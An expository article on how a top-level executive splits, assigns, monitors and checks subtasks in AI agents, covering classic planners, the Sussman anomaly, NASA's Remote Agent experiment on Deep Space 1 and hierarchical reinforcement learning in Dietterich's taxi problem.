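# Executive control in artificial agents: how a top-level coordinator runs a hierarchy of subtasks

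## What an executive does, and why finished subtasks do not guarantee a finished goal

Many artificial agents (programs that pursue a goal over a series of steps) split their goal into subtasks, hand these to other processes and combine the results. The executive is the top-level process that splits the goal, assigns the subtasks, tracks them and decides when the goal is met. It can be a program, a trained model or a person, and is also called the orchestrator, lead agent, manager or root planner in the literature. A worker, or subagent, is a process that carries out one subtask and reports to whoever assigned it.

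The term "executive" is nearly as old as the field of artificial intelligence. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) described the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in elementary logic. An "executive process" coordinated the program's several proof methods and selected the subproblems for them to work on.

An executive splits the goal, assigns the parts, monitors the work, integrates the results, checks whether the goal has been met and stops. For example, a woman organising a one-day conference with three helpers splits the job into finding a hall, booking speakers and attracting an audience. She assigns one part to each helper, with a brief that gives the objective, the background, the means (a budget, a list of addresses) and the form in which she wants the answer. She monitors the work by phoning the helpers in the second week, and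 when the one booking speakers falls ill, she gives that part to somebody else. When the results come in, she integrates them. If the hall is free only on Tuesday and the speakers can come only on Wednesday, one of the two has to move. She then checks whether the conference can take place. She stops when everything is ready or the money has run out.

The goal check is easy to leave out because the helpers have already reported success by then. Suppose all three do so. The hall seats 80, five speakers have confirmed, and 120 people have accepted the invitation. Every report is true and every helper followed the brief, but the audience won't fit in the hall. A better brief might have prevented this, but when the search for a hall began, nobody knew how many people would accept. Counting the successful reports won't reveal the problem, so someone has to check the results together against the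 whole goal.

Simple programs can have the same gap. The textbook section *Hierarchical Control* describes a delivery robot that must visit a list of named places. The top layer of its controller takes the first place on the list, looks up the coordinates and passes them to a middle layer with a limit of 200 steps. The middle layer steers towards the target, turning left whenever a whisker sensor touches an obstacle, until the robot is close enough or the steps run out. It then reports whether the robot arrived. In the published code, the top layer ignores this report, removes the place from the list and moves on to the next, stopping when the list is empty. A robot blocked by a wall on every route would therefore finish its list without visiting any of the places. In the simulation that accompanies the code, the robot does reach all four stops, past two obstacles. A line or two of code would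 keep an unreached place on the list, but the executive would still have the harder task of deciding whether to retry it, skip it or ask for help.

### The task tree and the call stack

A task tree has the goal at the top, its subtasks below it, and their subtasks below them. Its depth is the number of levels. The tree is branching when several subtasks of one parent run at the same time, as when the three helpers work in the same weeks. Recursion means that the same procedure that split the parent also splits the child. For example, the helper in charge of speakers may treat "find speakers" as a goal, divide it into a keynote and a panel, and assign them to two friends, which makes her their executive while she remains a worker for the organiser.

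Computer programs keep track of recursion with a call stack, which works like a clerk's pile of index cards. The clerk writes each job on a card and works only on the top one. If that job needs another done first, he notes on its card where he stopped and puts a card for the new job on top. When he finishes the new job, he copies its result onto the card beneath, throws the top card away and returns to the earlier job. In the same way, a parent task waits while its child runs, then resumes where it stopped, however deep the stack gets.

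With the pile, however, only one card is active at a time, and a waiting parent does nothing, not even monitoring. If the child never finishes, neither does the parent, which is one reason the delivery robot's top layer sends a step limit with each target. Branching needs more machinery than the pile provides, because several children work at once. The parent must either sit idle until the last one reports or keep running and read reports as they arrive. The design must also specify in advance what happens to the other children when one fails.

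### Goal stacks, task networks and impasses

Recursion suited the Logic Theorist well because each subproblem was of the same type as the original, so the program could apply all its methods again. Newell and colleagues traced its attempt to prove "p implies p". The program first looked for a known theorem that would yield the expression by substituting one variable for another, and found none. It then looked for a theorem of the form "A implies (p implies p)", because proving A would then prove the expression. It found one, but A was just "p", which can't be proved because p may be false. Finally, it tried to chain two implications. It already had "p implies (p or p)", so it needed only "(p or p) implies p", which was an axiom. The tree of subproblems grew as the program worked. Given the axioms of *Principia Mathematica* and allowed to reuse whatever it had already proved, the program proved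 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter.

Logic makes an executive's job easier. The subproblems were alternatives, so solving any one of them proved the theorem above it. Nothing the program did later could make a proved theorem false.

That protection disappears once actions change the world. The General Problem Solver, which the same three researchers built in 1957, and the later planner STRIPS both used a strategy called means-ends analysis. Sacerdoti described the steps in a survey of the field in *AI Magazine* in the winter of 1980–81. The program compares the present state with the goal state and picks the action that would most reduce the difference. If the action is possible now, the program applies it and compares again. If not, the program takes the conditions that would make the action possible as a new subgoal and runs the same strategy on that before returning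 to the postponed action. The unfinished goals form a goal stack, which corresponds to the clerk's pile of goal cards.

Hierarchical task network planning starts from tasks to perform instead of states to reach. A primitive task is an action the agent can execute directly. The agent cannot execute a compound task directly, so the planner uses a method to replace it with simpler tasks. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014) defines a task network as a pair (T, ψ), where T is a finite set of tasks and ψ is a set of constraints on them, such as their order. A method is a pair of a compound task and the task network that may replace it. The planner begins with an initial network and keeps replacing compound tasks until only primitive ones remain. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026) describes the resulting tree as having primitive tasks as leaves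 and compound tasks as internal nodes. If several methods fit one task, the planner must choose among them by their preconditions or try more than one.

*Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) defines a planning problem as a domain with its methods, an initial state, and a sequence of tasks, without a description of the desired end state. The planner can therefore expand every task correctly and still produce a plan that fails to achieve the intended goal, if whoever wrote the methods overlooked something. In classical systems, people wrote the methods by hand. Later systems learn the hierarchy of subtasks from reward or use a language model to divide tasks into subtasks.

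John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began Soar at Carnegie Mellon University in 1983 as a cognitive architecture, a fixed set of mechanisms meant to serve for any task. At each step Soar selects one operator, or possible next move. According to *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a tie between operators, a conflict, a rejection or the lack of any candidate counts as an impasse, and the impasse creates a substate with its own decision process. According to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), the substate contains the reason for the impasse and a link to the state above, which stays in memory. Soar removes the substate when the impasse is resolved. The substates work like a call stack and form a tree of subtasks, but nobody decides in advance where the tree will divide. Unlike a task network planner, which splits a task because it is compound,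 Soar creates a subtask because it cannot select an operator. A process called chunking then turns the work done in the substate into a rule, so that the same impasse need not arise again.

According to *Flexibly Instructable Agents*, a Soar agent also needs to know the termination conditions of each operator, which state what the operator is meant to achieve. These conditions are a proper check on a subtask at the moment it ends, but a condition that holds then may no longer hold ten steps later.

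### The Sussman anomaly

The standard demonstration uses three toy blocks. Blocks A and B stand on the table, and block C stands on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The agent can move only one block at a time, and that block must have nothing on top of it. The goal divides naturally into two subgoals, "A on B" and "B on C", and an early planner would finish one before starting the other.

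Suppose the agent starts with the subgoal "A on B". C is in the way, so the agent moves C to the table and then puts A on B, which achieves the subgoal. The next subgoal is "B on C", but A is now on top of B. The agent has to take A off, which undoes the first subgoal, then put B on C and put A on B again. Building the tower this way takes five moves.

Starting with "B on C" is worse. The agent achieves this subgoal in one move, but C is still on A, so A is now at the bottom of a stack of three. To reach A, the agent must take B off C, which undoes the finished subgoal, and then move C to the table. If it keeps treating the subgoals one at a time, it next puts A on B, finds that B is no longer on C, takes A off, puts B on C and puts A back on B, for a total of seven moves.

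Three moves are enough: C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B. The first is a step toward "A on B", the second completes "B on C", and the third returns to "A on B" and completes it. Cardiff University's *Blocks World* teaches the same interleaved solution.

With either wrong order, the planner correctly recorded a subgoal as achieved, but that subgoal later became false. An executive that marked "A on B" as done, then marked "B on C" as done and stopped, would have left A on the table. The executive therefore has to test whether both subgoals hold in the final state.

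The anomaly is named after Gerald Sussman, who identified it in his doctoral research. Sussman (1973), in *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition*, presented HACKER, a program that kept a library of procedures and wrote a new one when none fitted the problem. According to Sacerdoti, Sussman dealt with interfering subgoals by letting the planner assume at first that the subplans would not interfere, then repair the few kinds of bug that this assumption produces. Richard Waldinger and David Warren independently developed another technique, goal regression, which moves the second subgoal to an earlier point in the plan. In the blocks example, the planner has "C to the table, A onto B" and cannot add "B on C" at the end without undoing "A on B". So it tries to achieve "B on C" just before the last move, which works.

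Sacerdoti (1975), in *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, addressed the root of the problem, which is that the planner orders actions before it has a reason to. His representation of a plan fixes the order of two actions only where the order matters. In the blocks example, the planner first plans each subgoal separately from the starting position, then looks for clashes. "A on B" needs C moved to the table and then A moved onto B, while "B on C" needs only B moved onto C. Moving A onto B would cover B, so B has to move first. Moving B onto C would cover C, so C has to move before that. These constraints are enough to determine the three-move solution, which is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. This is a small, exact example of integration, and it depends on a description of how each action affects the conditions the others need, which an executive lacks if it receives only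 "done" from each worker.

Sacerdoti's survey also describes an early goal check. Planners that refine a rough plan into a detailed one can produce a plan that looks sound at the top level but fails in the details. His remedy was to test, while expanding the plan, whether the detailed actions together still achieve the effects intended at the level above. Because of the hierarchy, only a few effects need testing. He also foresaw difficulty in deciding when to stop. Planners of the time aimed to satisfy their goals completely, which he thought impossible for systems acting in the real world. Such systems would need a ranking of goals and some way to recognise when they had done enough for the moment.

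### The arithmetic of many subtasks

Even when subtasks do not interfere with each other, a goal that requires many of them can fail often if each has a small chance of failing. Suppose a goal requires twenty subtasks, and each succeeds independently with a probability of 95%. The chance that all twenty succeed is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, so the executive fails to reach the goal almost two times in three.

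Now suppose a check after each subtask catches 80% of failures and never rejects good work. Each failure it catches gets one fresh attempt, which also has a 95% chance of success, independent of the first. Out of 100 subtasks, on average, 95 succeed at once, the check catches four of the five failures, and retrying those four adds 3.8 successes. The success rate per subtask is then 98.8%, so all twenty succeed about 79% of the time (0.988²⁰ ≈ 0.79).

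Under these assumptions, improving the check would help the executive far more than adding retries, because most of the remaining loss comes from failures that the check misses. Unlimited retries, with the same check after each attempt, would raise the 79% only to about 81%. A check that caught every failure would raise it to 95% with a single retry.

The assumption that workers fail independently is the one to doubt. If all twenty receive the same mistaken brief, they tend to fail together, and a retry under that brief fails as well. In the extreme case, where they all succeed or all fail, the chance of complete success is 95% without a retry, and a retry doesn't raise it. With or without independence, these figures give only the chance that every subtask succeeds. The chance of reaching the goal is lower if successful subtasks can still clash, as they did with the blocks and in the conference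 hall.

The main reason to branch is to save time. Eight ten-minute subtasks take 80 minutes in sequence. If they run in parallel, with two minutes to assign them and six to combine the results, the job takes 2 + 10 + 6 = 18 minutes. The critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, is then 18 minutes long, and adding workers cannot make the job any shorter than that. This calculation assumes that eight workers are free, that the subtasks are independent and take exactly ten minutes each, and that combining starts only when the last result is in. It also assumes that running the subtasks in sequence requires no assigning or combining.

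Small changes to the subtasks can add many minutes to the total. If one subtask takes 25 minutes, the total is 33, and the other seven workers are idle for 15 minutes. If one subtask needs the result of another, the total is 28. Cutting the work into smaller pieces cannot bring the time below the eight minutes of assigning and combining, and smaller pieces usually mean more to combine. Branching does not save labour either, since the 18-minute version uses 88 minutes of it, eight more than the slow version.

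*Generating Project Networks* (Tate, 1977) linked this kind of scheduling to artificial intelligence. Project managers already had mathematical techniques for scheduling networks of jobs, but most planning programs produced a single fixed sequence, which left little room to apply those techniques. Tate wanted planners to avoid every ordering that the task did not require. This does not help in the blocks example, where the required orderings fix the sequence of all three moves and a second worker would not save any moves.

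The cases that follow, from 1999 to 2026, differ in who or what does the executive's six jobs. On the spacecraft Deep Space 1, the executive was a fixed program. In most of the later systems it is a trained model, which shares the jobs with the harness, an ordinary program around the model that starts the workers and passes messages. In the rewrite of the software project Bun, the executive was a person. In several 2026 experiments nobody appointed an executive, so the six jobs were left to whichever agent took them up, or were not done.

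## Remote Agent on Deep Space 1: a program in charge of a spacecraft

In May 1999 a program named Remote Agent controlled Deep Space 1, a NASA probe on its way to an asteroid, in two runs during one week. Engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) built it as one of twelve new technologies for the probe to test. Spacecraft of the time mostly followed timed lists of commands that people on the ground had written and checked beforehand. *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998) puts the ground crews of traditional planetary missions at 100 to 300 people. It attributes the size of the crew for Cassini, the Saturn mission, to the effort of preparing for things that might go wrong.

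Remote Agent received goals and had to work out how to turn them into individual hardware commands. Bernard, Gamble and colleagues report in *Remote Agent Experiment* that the mission profile for the experiment contained only two goals: spend an hour a day determining the probe's orbit, and run the ion engine for at most twelve hours.

### Three programs and their messages

Remote Agent's Smart Executive did only some of an executive's jobs. A small module called the mission manager stored the long-term goals and selected those for the next few days. A planner divided the selected goals into tasks, the Smart Executive broke those tasks into commands and ran them, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone inferred the hardware's state.

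| From | To | Message |
|---|---|---|
| People on the ground | Mission manager | Goals for the whole experiment |
| Mission manager | Planner | Goals for the next period, with the spacecraft's starting state |
| Planner | Smart Executive | A plan |
| Smart Executive | Flight software (the probe's ordinary control program), observed by Livingstone | One command at a time |
| Livingstone | Smart Executive | The inferred state of the hardware and, on request, a repair action |
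| Smart Executive | Mission manager and planner | The present or expected state, and a request for a new plan |

The planner worked from a written model of the spacecraft and its rules, such as a ban on taking pictures while the engine was running. The probe needed pictures of asteroids to determine its orbit, so the planner queried the navigation software for suitable asteroids. The camera had to point at the asteroid, so the planner added a turn if the probe was facing elsewhere. This resembles the means-ends analysis of early planners, except that the planner also had to schedule actions in time and stay within a power budget. In the model, a period of thrusting took 2,416 watts, required the probe to hold one direction throughout, and had to be immediately preceded and followed by engine standby.

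The planner therefore did much of the integration before anything ran. For example, it would not schedule two tasks at the same time if together they needed more power than the solar panels could supply. But it left some details to the Smart Executive. Muscettola and colleagues described a plan as an envelope of acceptable behaviours, with ranges for start and end times, from which the Executive chose as events unfolded.

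For the experiment, the planner took 50 to 90 minutes on the probe's processor to produce a plan of 15 to 25 executable activities. Each plan could include an activity that requested the next one, so that the planner could work while the current plan ran. In an emergency, the probe might have no valid plan to follow while it waited for a new one, so quick reactions had to come from the other two programs.

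The Smart Executive broke a task into smaller steps only when it was time to run it. For example, it expanded "take navigation images" into a series of exposures and a check that the camera stayed on. Some tasks had several methods. To reach a given thrust, the executive used one procedure if the engine was in standby and another if it was already running. In any other state, the task failed.

Livingstone had a model of each component with its normal and faulty modes. A switch, for example, could be on, off, stuck on or stuck off, among other modes, and an "unknown" mode covered unforeseen faults. After each command, Livingstone searched for the most likely combination of modes that matched the sensor readings. The sensors had faulty modes too, so a reading of "on" after an "off" command could mean a stuck switch or a broken sensor. Other readings, such as the electric current, could help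 distinguish the two.

### Locks, deadlines and repairs

The Smart Executive ran its tasks in parallel threads, which are separate lines of execution within one program. Threads could conflict, for example when one needed the camera on and another tried to turn it off. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, explains how the program handled such conflicts. Before a task set a property of the spacecraft, it had to lock that property in a shared table. A separate database recorded which properties currently held. A monitoring process called the daemon waited until the table or the database changed, then compared the two. If a locked property no longer held, the daemon interrupted the tasks that depended on it and started a recovery.

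A lock is a practical solution to the problem in the blocks example, where the planner recorded "A on B" as achieved and never checked it again. The system keeps monitoring a locked condition for as long as some task needs it.

Repairs could also interfere with other work. On Deep Space 1, the swivelling mounts of the engine and the solar panels communicated with the main computer through the same circuit board. Turning the board off and on might fix a fault in the engine mount but would also temporarily cut off control of the panels. The Smart Executive therefore sent Livingstone the conditions that the repair had to establish and those it had to preserve. Livingstone searched for the easiest state to reach that satisfied them and returned the first action towards it.

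If such a repair finished within the slack in the plan, the task continued without involving the planner. The Smart Executive abandoned a plan when Livingstone had no repairs left to suggest or when a hard deadline passed.

### A camera that would not switch off

The team could not count on a real failure during the experiment, so they simulated several by feeding Remote Agent false sensor readings. In one, the camera's power switch appeared to be stuck on.

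The planner had scheduled the camera to turn off after a session of navigation pictures. When the Smart Executive issued the command, Livingstone predicted the readings that should follow. The false readings still showed the camera on, so Livingstone inferred a fault and reported it. The Smart Executive then requested a repair and carried out the suggested action, and Livingstone observed the result. Throughout, the original task remained active and the plan counted as on course.

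After repeated attempts to turn the camera off failed, Livingstone classified the switch as permanently stuck. The Smart Executive ended the task and discarded the rest of the plan, since later tasks might have relied on the camera being off. It put the probe into a safe standby state and requested a new plan, including the camera's condition in the starting state. The planner produced a plan that left the camera on, and the Smart Executive resumed work.

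A local repair is meant to restore the conditions that the plan assumed, whereas replanning produces a new plan for the changed conditions. With these planning times, replanning could leave the probe idle for an hour or more. That was tolerable during a quiet cruise, but Bernard and colleagues considered the planner unsuitable when the probe had to respond within seconds or a few minutes.

In March 1999, the people in charge of the probe had ruled that Remote Agent must not switch the camera off, because they were worried about its temperature. In the version that flew, the simulated fault lasted for the entire scenario, which also kept the program from ever switching the camera off.

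### The first run

The team originally designed two scenarios. The first was a twelve-hour test to build confidence, in which Remote Agent would execute a plan made on the ground without using the ion engine. The second was a full test lasting six days. After the project limited thrusting to about twelve hours, the team compressed the full test into two days. On May 6, an anomaly on the probe delayed the experiment, and the project reserved another week to prepare for the asteroid encounter. Only the week of May 17 remained, so the project agreed to skip the twelve-hour scenario and start with the two-day one.

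The run began on Monday, May 17, at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time. Almost at once, the team was surprised to see the planner backtracking (undoing choices and trying others) far more while making its first plan than it had in a test the day before. They later traced this to a file of target asteroids that was different on the probe and on the ground. The planner had solved a slightly different problem from the one in the test, and its plan was correct.

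Remote Agent then handled the camera fault, replanned, turned the probe towards its asteroids, took the pictures and started the engine. At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday the team realised that Remote Agent had not shut the engine down as expected. According to JPL's status report, carried in Space Daily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), the part that issued commands had stopped while other parts kept working.

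The spacecraft was healthy, and by most signs so was the program. Its components sent regular "still alive" signals, but these show only that a process is running, not that the plan is advancing. People noticed the stall because an expected command was missing. Magentic-One, a later system, uses a language model for this kind of check.

Remote Agent also sent the ground a record of the messages between its parts. With this record, the team could rule out that the plan had been deliberately abandoned or that a single command had been lost. They gathered more information through the Smart Executive's facility for low-level commands, then stopped the experiment. They had found the cause by late afternoon.

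### Two threads waiting for each other

The fault was a deadlock between two threads of the Smart Executive. Each was waiting for a signal that only the other could send.

Havelund and colleagues reproduce the faulty loop. The first thread checks a counter that goes up with every signal from the second. If the counter has not changed, the first thread goes to sleep until the next signal arrives. When it wakes, it notes the new count and sends a signal back. The counter is there to prevent the thread from going to sleep when a signal has already come in, and it nearly always works. The deadlock needs this sequence:

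1. The first thread checks the counter, finds nothing new and is about to sleep.
2. Before it does, the second thread runs and sends its signal. The counter goes up, but no sleeping thread is there to wake.
3. The first thread carries on from where it was and goes to sleep.
4. The second thread waits for the reply, which the first will send only after waking.

The fix is to put the check and the sleep in a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads cannot interrupt. The signal then comes either before the check, which detects it, or after the thread has gone to sleep, in which case it wakes the thread.

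This fault can occur when subprocesses run in parallel and wait for each other's messages, because they can end up waiting in a circle. It doesn't occur in an ordinary call stack, where a child never waits for its parent. No thread in the circle has failed or reported an error, so nothing triggers a retry. Livingstone could not diagnose the problem because its models covered the spacecraft's hardware, and the fault was in the code that ran the plan.

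### Why testing had missed it

Muscettola told McHale, who covered the experiment for a trade publication, that the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without meeting this bug. If each run had carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of deadlock, the chance of 3,000 clean runs would have been about 5% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Either the first flight was very unlucky or deadlock was more likely in flight than on the ground. Havelund and colleagues give the second explanation. The order in which threads run depends on the operating system and the other active tasks, and testers don't control that order.

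The team had also focused its tests on the models of the spacecraft, expecting them to exercise the underlying engines too. Bernard and colleagues concluded that this was not enough for a program with parallel threads, and that the logic of the engines needed formal verification.

In 1997, a group at Ames had already checked part of the Smart Executive with a model checker, a program that explores every order in which the threads of a simplified model can run. They reduced about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model and found five errors. One was the same gap between checking and sleeping, in the daemon that watched the lock table. Building the model took about twelve person-weeks, and running the checks took another week. The group was evaluating the method and had no mandate to verify the whole program. After the exercise ended, the developers repeated the checking-and-sleeping error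 in the code that later failed in flight.

After the flight, the same group tested itself on the failure. The developers gave the group the source code on a Friday without revealing where the fault was. Some members picked out roughly 700 suspicious lines, and others built a model of those lines and found the deadlock by Sunday morning. The test was not fully blind, because the group had heard that the failure involved communication between two processes, and members recognised the pattern from 1997. The result is good evidence that a model checker can confirm a suspicion quickly, but weaker evidence that it would have found this error in the complete program without such help.

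### The second run

An estimated 70% of the experiment's objectives were complete when the first run stopped. To complete the rest, the team designed and tested a new six-hour scenario overnight. It included engine thrusting, three simulated faults and two back-to-back plans. The team also wrote a patch for the deadlock.

The project accepted the scenario but rejected the patch as insufficiently tested. Judging by the ground tests, the deadlock was also very unlikely to recur within six hours. Those tests had just proved a poor guide to conditions in flight, so that estimate deserved little weight, but a hurried change to the code was also risky. The team prepared a procedure that would achieve most of the objectives even if the threads deadlocked again.

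The second run, on Friday, May 21, went well until the engine was due to start. A sensor message then disappeared between the flight software and Remote Agent, which left the program with a wrong estimate of the engine's state. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that Remote Agent stopped sending start-up commands when the confirmation did not arrive, a response the team considered correct. The error was harmless and the scenario continued. Nobody established why the message was lost. Resending the readings at regular intervals would have avoided the problem, but the team had judged this outside the scope of the experiment.

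JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) announced the outcome on June 7. The objectives were to demonstrate abilities such as planning on board, rejecting low-priority goals that could not be achieved, replanning after a simulated failure, and keeping a required condition true despite faults. The team could demonstrate some in the first run and the others in the second. A score of 100% therefore means that each ability worked in space, although the first run ended early and the second continued with a mistaken record of the engine. It is not an estimate of how often such a program would complete a mission unattended. The first run lasted 29 hours, according to McHale, and for at least nine of those the team knew that the plan had stalled.

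### Who could stop the program

People decided in advance how much to delegate to the program. Bernard and colleagues list six levels of autonomy. At the lowest, ground controllers send commands directly, without involving the Smart Executive. At level 3, people make the plan and the Smart Executive runs it, as in the cancelled twelve-hour scenario. At level 6, people supply only the goals, and the program makes and runs the plan.

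Even at level 6, ground controllers could change the goals during the run or correct Livingstone's record of the hardware. Unlike the person who supervised the language-model agents in the Bun rewrite, they did not assign the subtasks, but they did judge whether the results served the mission as a whole. For instance, the twelve-hour limit on thrusting was meant to keep the probe on course for its asteroid in July, which was not one of Remote Agent's two goals.

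The flight software had authority over Remote Agent too. Its fault protection reacted at a slightly higher threshold, so Remote Agent had the first chance to deal with a problem. If Remote Agent took too long, the flight software would shut it down and handle the fault itself. This backup mattered most while the probe was taking navigation pictures, because it could not communicate with Earth then.

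A single command, from the ground or from the fault protection, could disable Remote Agent. A module in the flight software carried out the shutdown, first cutting off all messages between Remote Agent and the rest of the spacecraft, then ending the program. The shutdown did not require a response from the Smart Executive, so the Executive's deadlocked threads could not block it.

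## The taxi problem: learning a hierarchy of subtasks by reward

Engineers wrote every method that Remote Agent used to break a task into commands. A program can also use reinforcement learning to learn how to carry out its subtasks and when to start each one. In reinforcement learning, a program takes a series of actions and receives a number called the reward after each one. It learns a policy by trial and error. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state of the program's surroundings, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

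Dietterich (1999), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, added subtasks to this kind of learning and illustrated the method with a taxi. The taxi drives on a five-by-five grid with four squares marked R, G, B and Y. A passenger waits at one marked square and wants to go to one of the four. The taxi can move north, south, east or west, pick the passenger up or put the passenger down. It loses one point for each action, gains 20 for a delivery and loses ten for trying to pick up or put down in the wrong place. The 25 taxi positions, five passenger locations (the marked squares and the taxi itself) and four destinations give 500 states.

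The usual method at the time, Q-learning, has no subtasks, so Dietterich calls it flat. It keeps a table that estimates the total future reward for each action in each state, which takes 3,000 entries in the taxi problem. After every action, it adjusts the entry for that state and action towards the reward just received plus the best estimate for the next state.

### The taxi's task tree

Root, at the top of the tree, is the whole job and has two subtasks, Get and Put. Get uses Navigate to reach the passenger, then performs the pickup action. Put uses Navigate to reach the destination, then performs the putdown action. Navigate takes a target square and uses only the four moves. Because Get and Put share Navigate, the taxi has to learn how to drive to a given square only once.

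The programmer draws this tree and specifies, for each subtask, the states in which it ends, the actions or smaller subtasks it may use, and a pseudo-reward that rates how desirable each end state is. Together these resemble a brief with a completion test. Dietterich's algorithm, MAXQ-Q, then learns a policy for every subtask, including Root. Root's policy is the executive, although it only chooses among subtasks the programmer has already defined. The taxi carries out one action at a time, so no branches run in parallel, and no subtask may call itself.

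### What a subtask is worth

To choose its next step, a parent has to compare the possible children, counting both what each child costs and what remains to be done afterwards. Dietterich splits the estimate accordingly:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

Here i is the parent subtask, s is the current state, and a is the child that the parent might start, either a smaller subtask or a single action.

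- V(a, s) is the expected total reward while a runs, from state s until a ends.
- C(i, s, a), the completion function, is the expected total reward from the end of a until the end of i.
- Q(i, s, a) is therefore the expected total for the whole of i if it starts with a and then follows its own policy.

If a is itself a subtask, its V equals the Q of whichever child it chooses, so the same formula applies one level down. The calculation ends at a single action, whose V is just its expected immediate reward. (In tasks where later rewards count for less, C also includes a discount, which the taxi doesn't need.)

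In Dietterich's worked example, the passenger is at R and wants to go to B, and the taxi is one square south of R. Working up from the bottom of the tree:

1. The move north costs one point and completes Navigate, so Navigate is worth −1 + 0 = −1.
2. After Navigate, Get still needs the pickup, which costs one point. Get is worth −1 + (−1) = −2.
3. After Get, Root still needs seven moves and a putdown, which cost eight points, and then earns 20. Root is worth −2 + 12 = 10.

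A direct count gives the same result, since ten actions lose ten points and the delivery earns 20. The same formula shows why Navigate should not begin by going south. That move would also lose one point but would leave the taxi two moves from R, for a total of −1 + (−2) = −3 instead of −1.

Splitting the estimate saves memory only if subtasks leave out the information they don't need. If every part of the tree kept separate numbers for all 500 states, the taxi would need 14,000 numbers, more than four times as many as flat Q-learning. But the route to a given square is the same wherever the passenger is, so Navigate's completion tables shrink from 8,000 numbers to 400. Get always ends with the taxi at the passenger's starting square, so the estimated reward for finishing Root after Get depends only on the 16 combinations of start and destination. After all such reductions, Dietterich needs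 632 numbers for the whole tree.

### A room with two doors

When a subtask ignores most of the world, a good solution to it can still be bad for the overall task. Dietterich calls a policy hierarchically optimal if no other policy that fits the task tree has a higher expected total reward. He calls it recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask's own rewards, given the policies of the subtasks below it. Neither kind of policy is guaranteed to be the best possible, because the task tree may exclude the best one. MAXQ-Q converges to a recursively optimal policy.

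His example is a robot in a room with two doors. The goal is in the next room, two moves from the upper door and six from the lower. The first subtask, Exit, ends when the robot leaves the room by either door, and the second takes it to the goal. The robot loses one point for each move. It starts four moves from the upper door and three from the lower.

| Door | Moves to leave the room | Moves from door to goal | Whole route |
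|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Lower | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Exit's best policy is to leave by the lower door, which makes the whole route three moves longer. Both subtasks succeed, and unlike in the Sussman anomaly, neither undoes the other. The fault is in the definition of Exit, which treats the two doors as equally good.

A bonus of four points for the upper door fixes this. Within Exit, the upper door is now worth −4 + 4 = 0 and the lower −3, so the robot takes the upper one. Four is the right bonus because it equals the difference between the two remaining distances. But the bonus must not count in the parent task, Root, because the robot never earned those four points. MAXQ-Q therefore learns two completion functions for each subtask, one with the bonus for decisions inside the subtask and one without it for the parent.

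The programmer has to know the right bonus in advance, and if the goal moves to the bottom of the next room, the same bonus may send the robot the wrong way. To choose correctly for every goal, Exit would have to take the goal's position into account, and its tables would grow again. Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin had proposed an algorithm that starts with a guess for each door and corrects it from the solution of the whole problem, but it must solve the problem repeatedly and may be no faster than a flat method. Dietterich preferred to use subtasks that ignore their context, because they learn quickly and can be reused, and to correct them only where the loss matters. This is a reasonable choice when a detour adds three moves, but a poor one when the wrong exit makes the goal unreachable.

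Wrong end conditions can trap the robot in an endless loop. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the programmer lets the second subtask end successfully when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the second room. A door is closer than the goal from most squares, so the robot goes back into the first room. Exit then sends it out again, and the two subtasks keep succeeding in turn forever. Dietterich reports that such mistakes were easy to make. The programmer can fix this one by counting only arrival at the goal as success.

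### Waiting for a subtask or deciding again

The simplest way to run a learned hierarchy is call and return, which works like the clerk's pile of cards. The parent picks a child subtask and waits until the child reaches one of its end states. In a refinement, the program checks after every action whether any waiting parent has finished, and if one has, it stops every subtask below that parent. Neither version checks whether a running child is still the best choice.

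Dietterich tested how much waiting hurts performance by using a fickle passenger, who changes destination with probability 0.3 once the taxi has moved one square from the pickup point. On a seven-square trip, a taxi under call and return drives the remaining six squares to the old destination before Put can choose a new target.

The alternative is to decide again from Root after every action. Each time, the program adds up the values along every path from Root down to a single action and carries out the action at the end of the path with the highest total. The taxi therefore turns as soon as the passenger's destination changes. Dietterich proved that, if the stored values are correct, this never gives a lower expected total reward than the hierarchical policy they came from. It requires more learning, however, because a parent needs good estimates for every state, not just those where a child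 may start or end, as under call and return. Training also has to begin with call and return, because a parent cannot learn where a child ends if the program keeps interrupting the child. In the taxi experiment, Dietterich therefore let the program run up to 500 actions before re-deciding and cut this limit by ten after each trial, until it was re-deciding after every action.

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave a more general account of courses of action that last several steps, which they called options. An option has three parts:

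- an initiation set I, the states in which the agent may start it;
- a policy π, which gives the probability of each action while the option runs;
- a termination condition β, which gives for each state the probability that the option stops there.

Opening a door is an example of an option. The agent may start this option wherever there is a door. It follows a policy of reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and the option stops when the door is open. A single action counts as an option that lasts one step, so a higher-level policy can choose among long and short options in the same way.

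An option can also stop after a fixed time if its termination condition is allowed to depend on what has happened since it started. The delivery robot's limit of 200 steps could be defined this way. In MAXQ, a subtask can end only when the state of the world meets a condition, so the programmer would have to add a step counter to the state to impose the same limit.

Sutton and colleagues also studied interruption, which lets an agent abandon an option before it finishes. At each step, the agent compares the value of continuing the current option with the value of choosing again under its existing policy. If continuing is worth less, it stops and chooses again. Suppose a robot is heading for a landmark five moves away, and the goal is six moves beyond it. Its policy would now pick an option that reaches the goal in eight moves. With a reward of −1 per move, continuing is worth −11 and choosing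 again is worth −8, so the robot switches to the new option.

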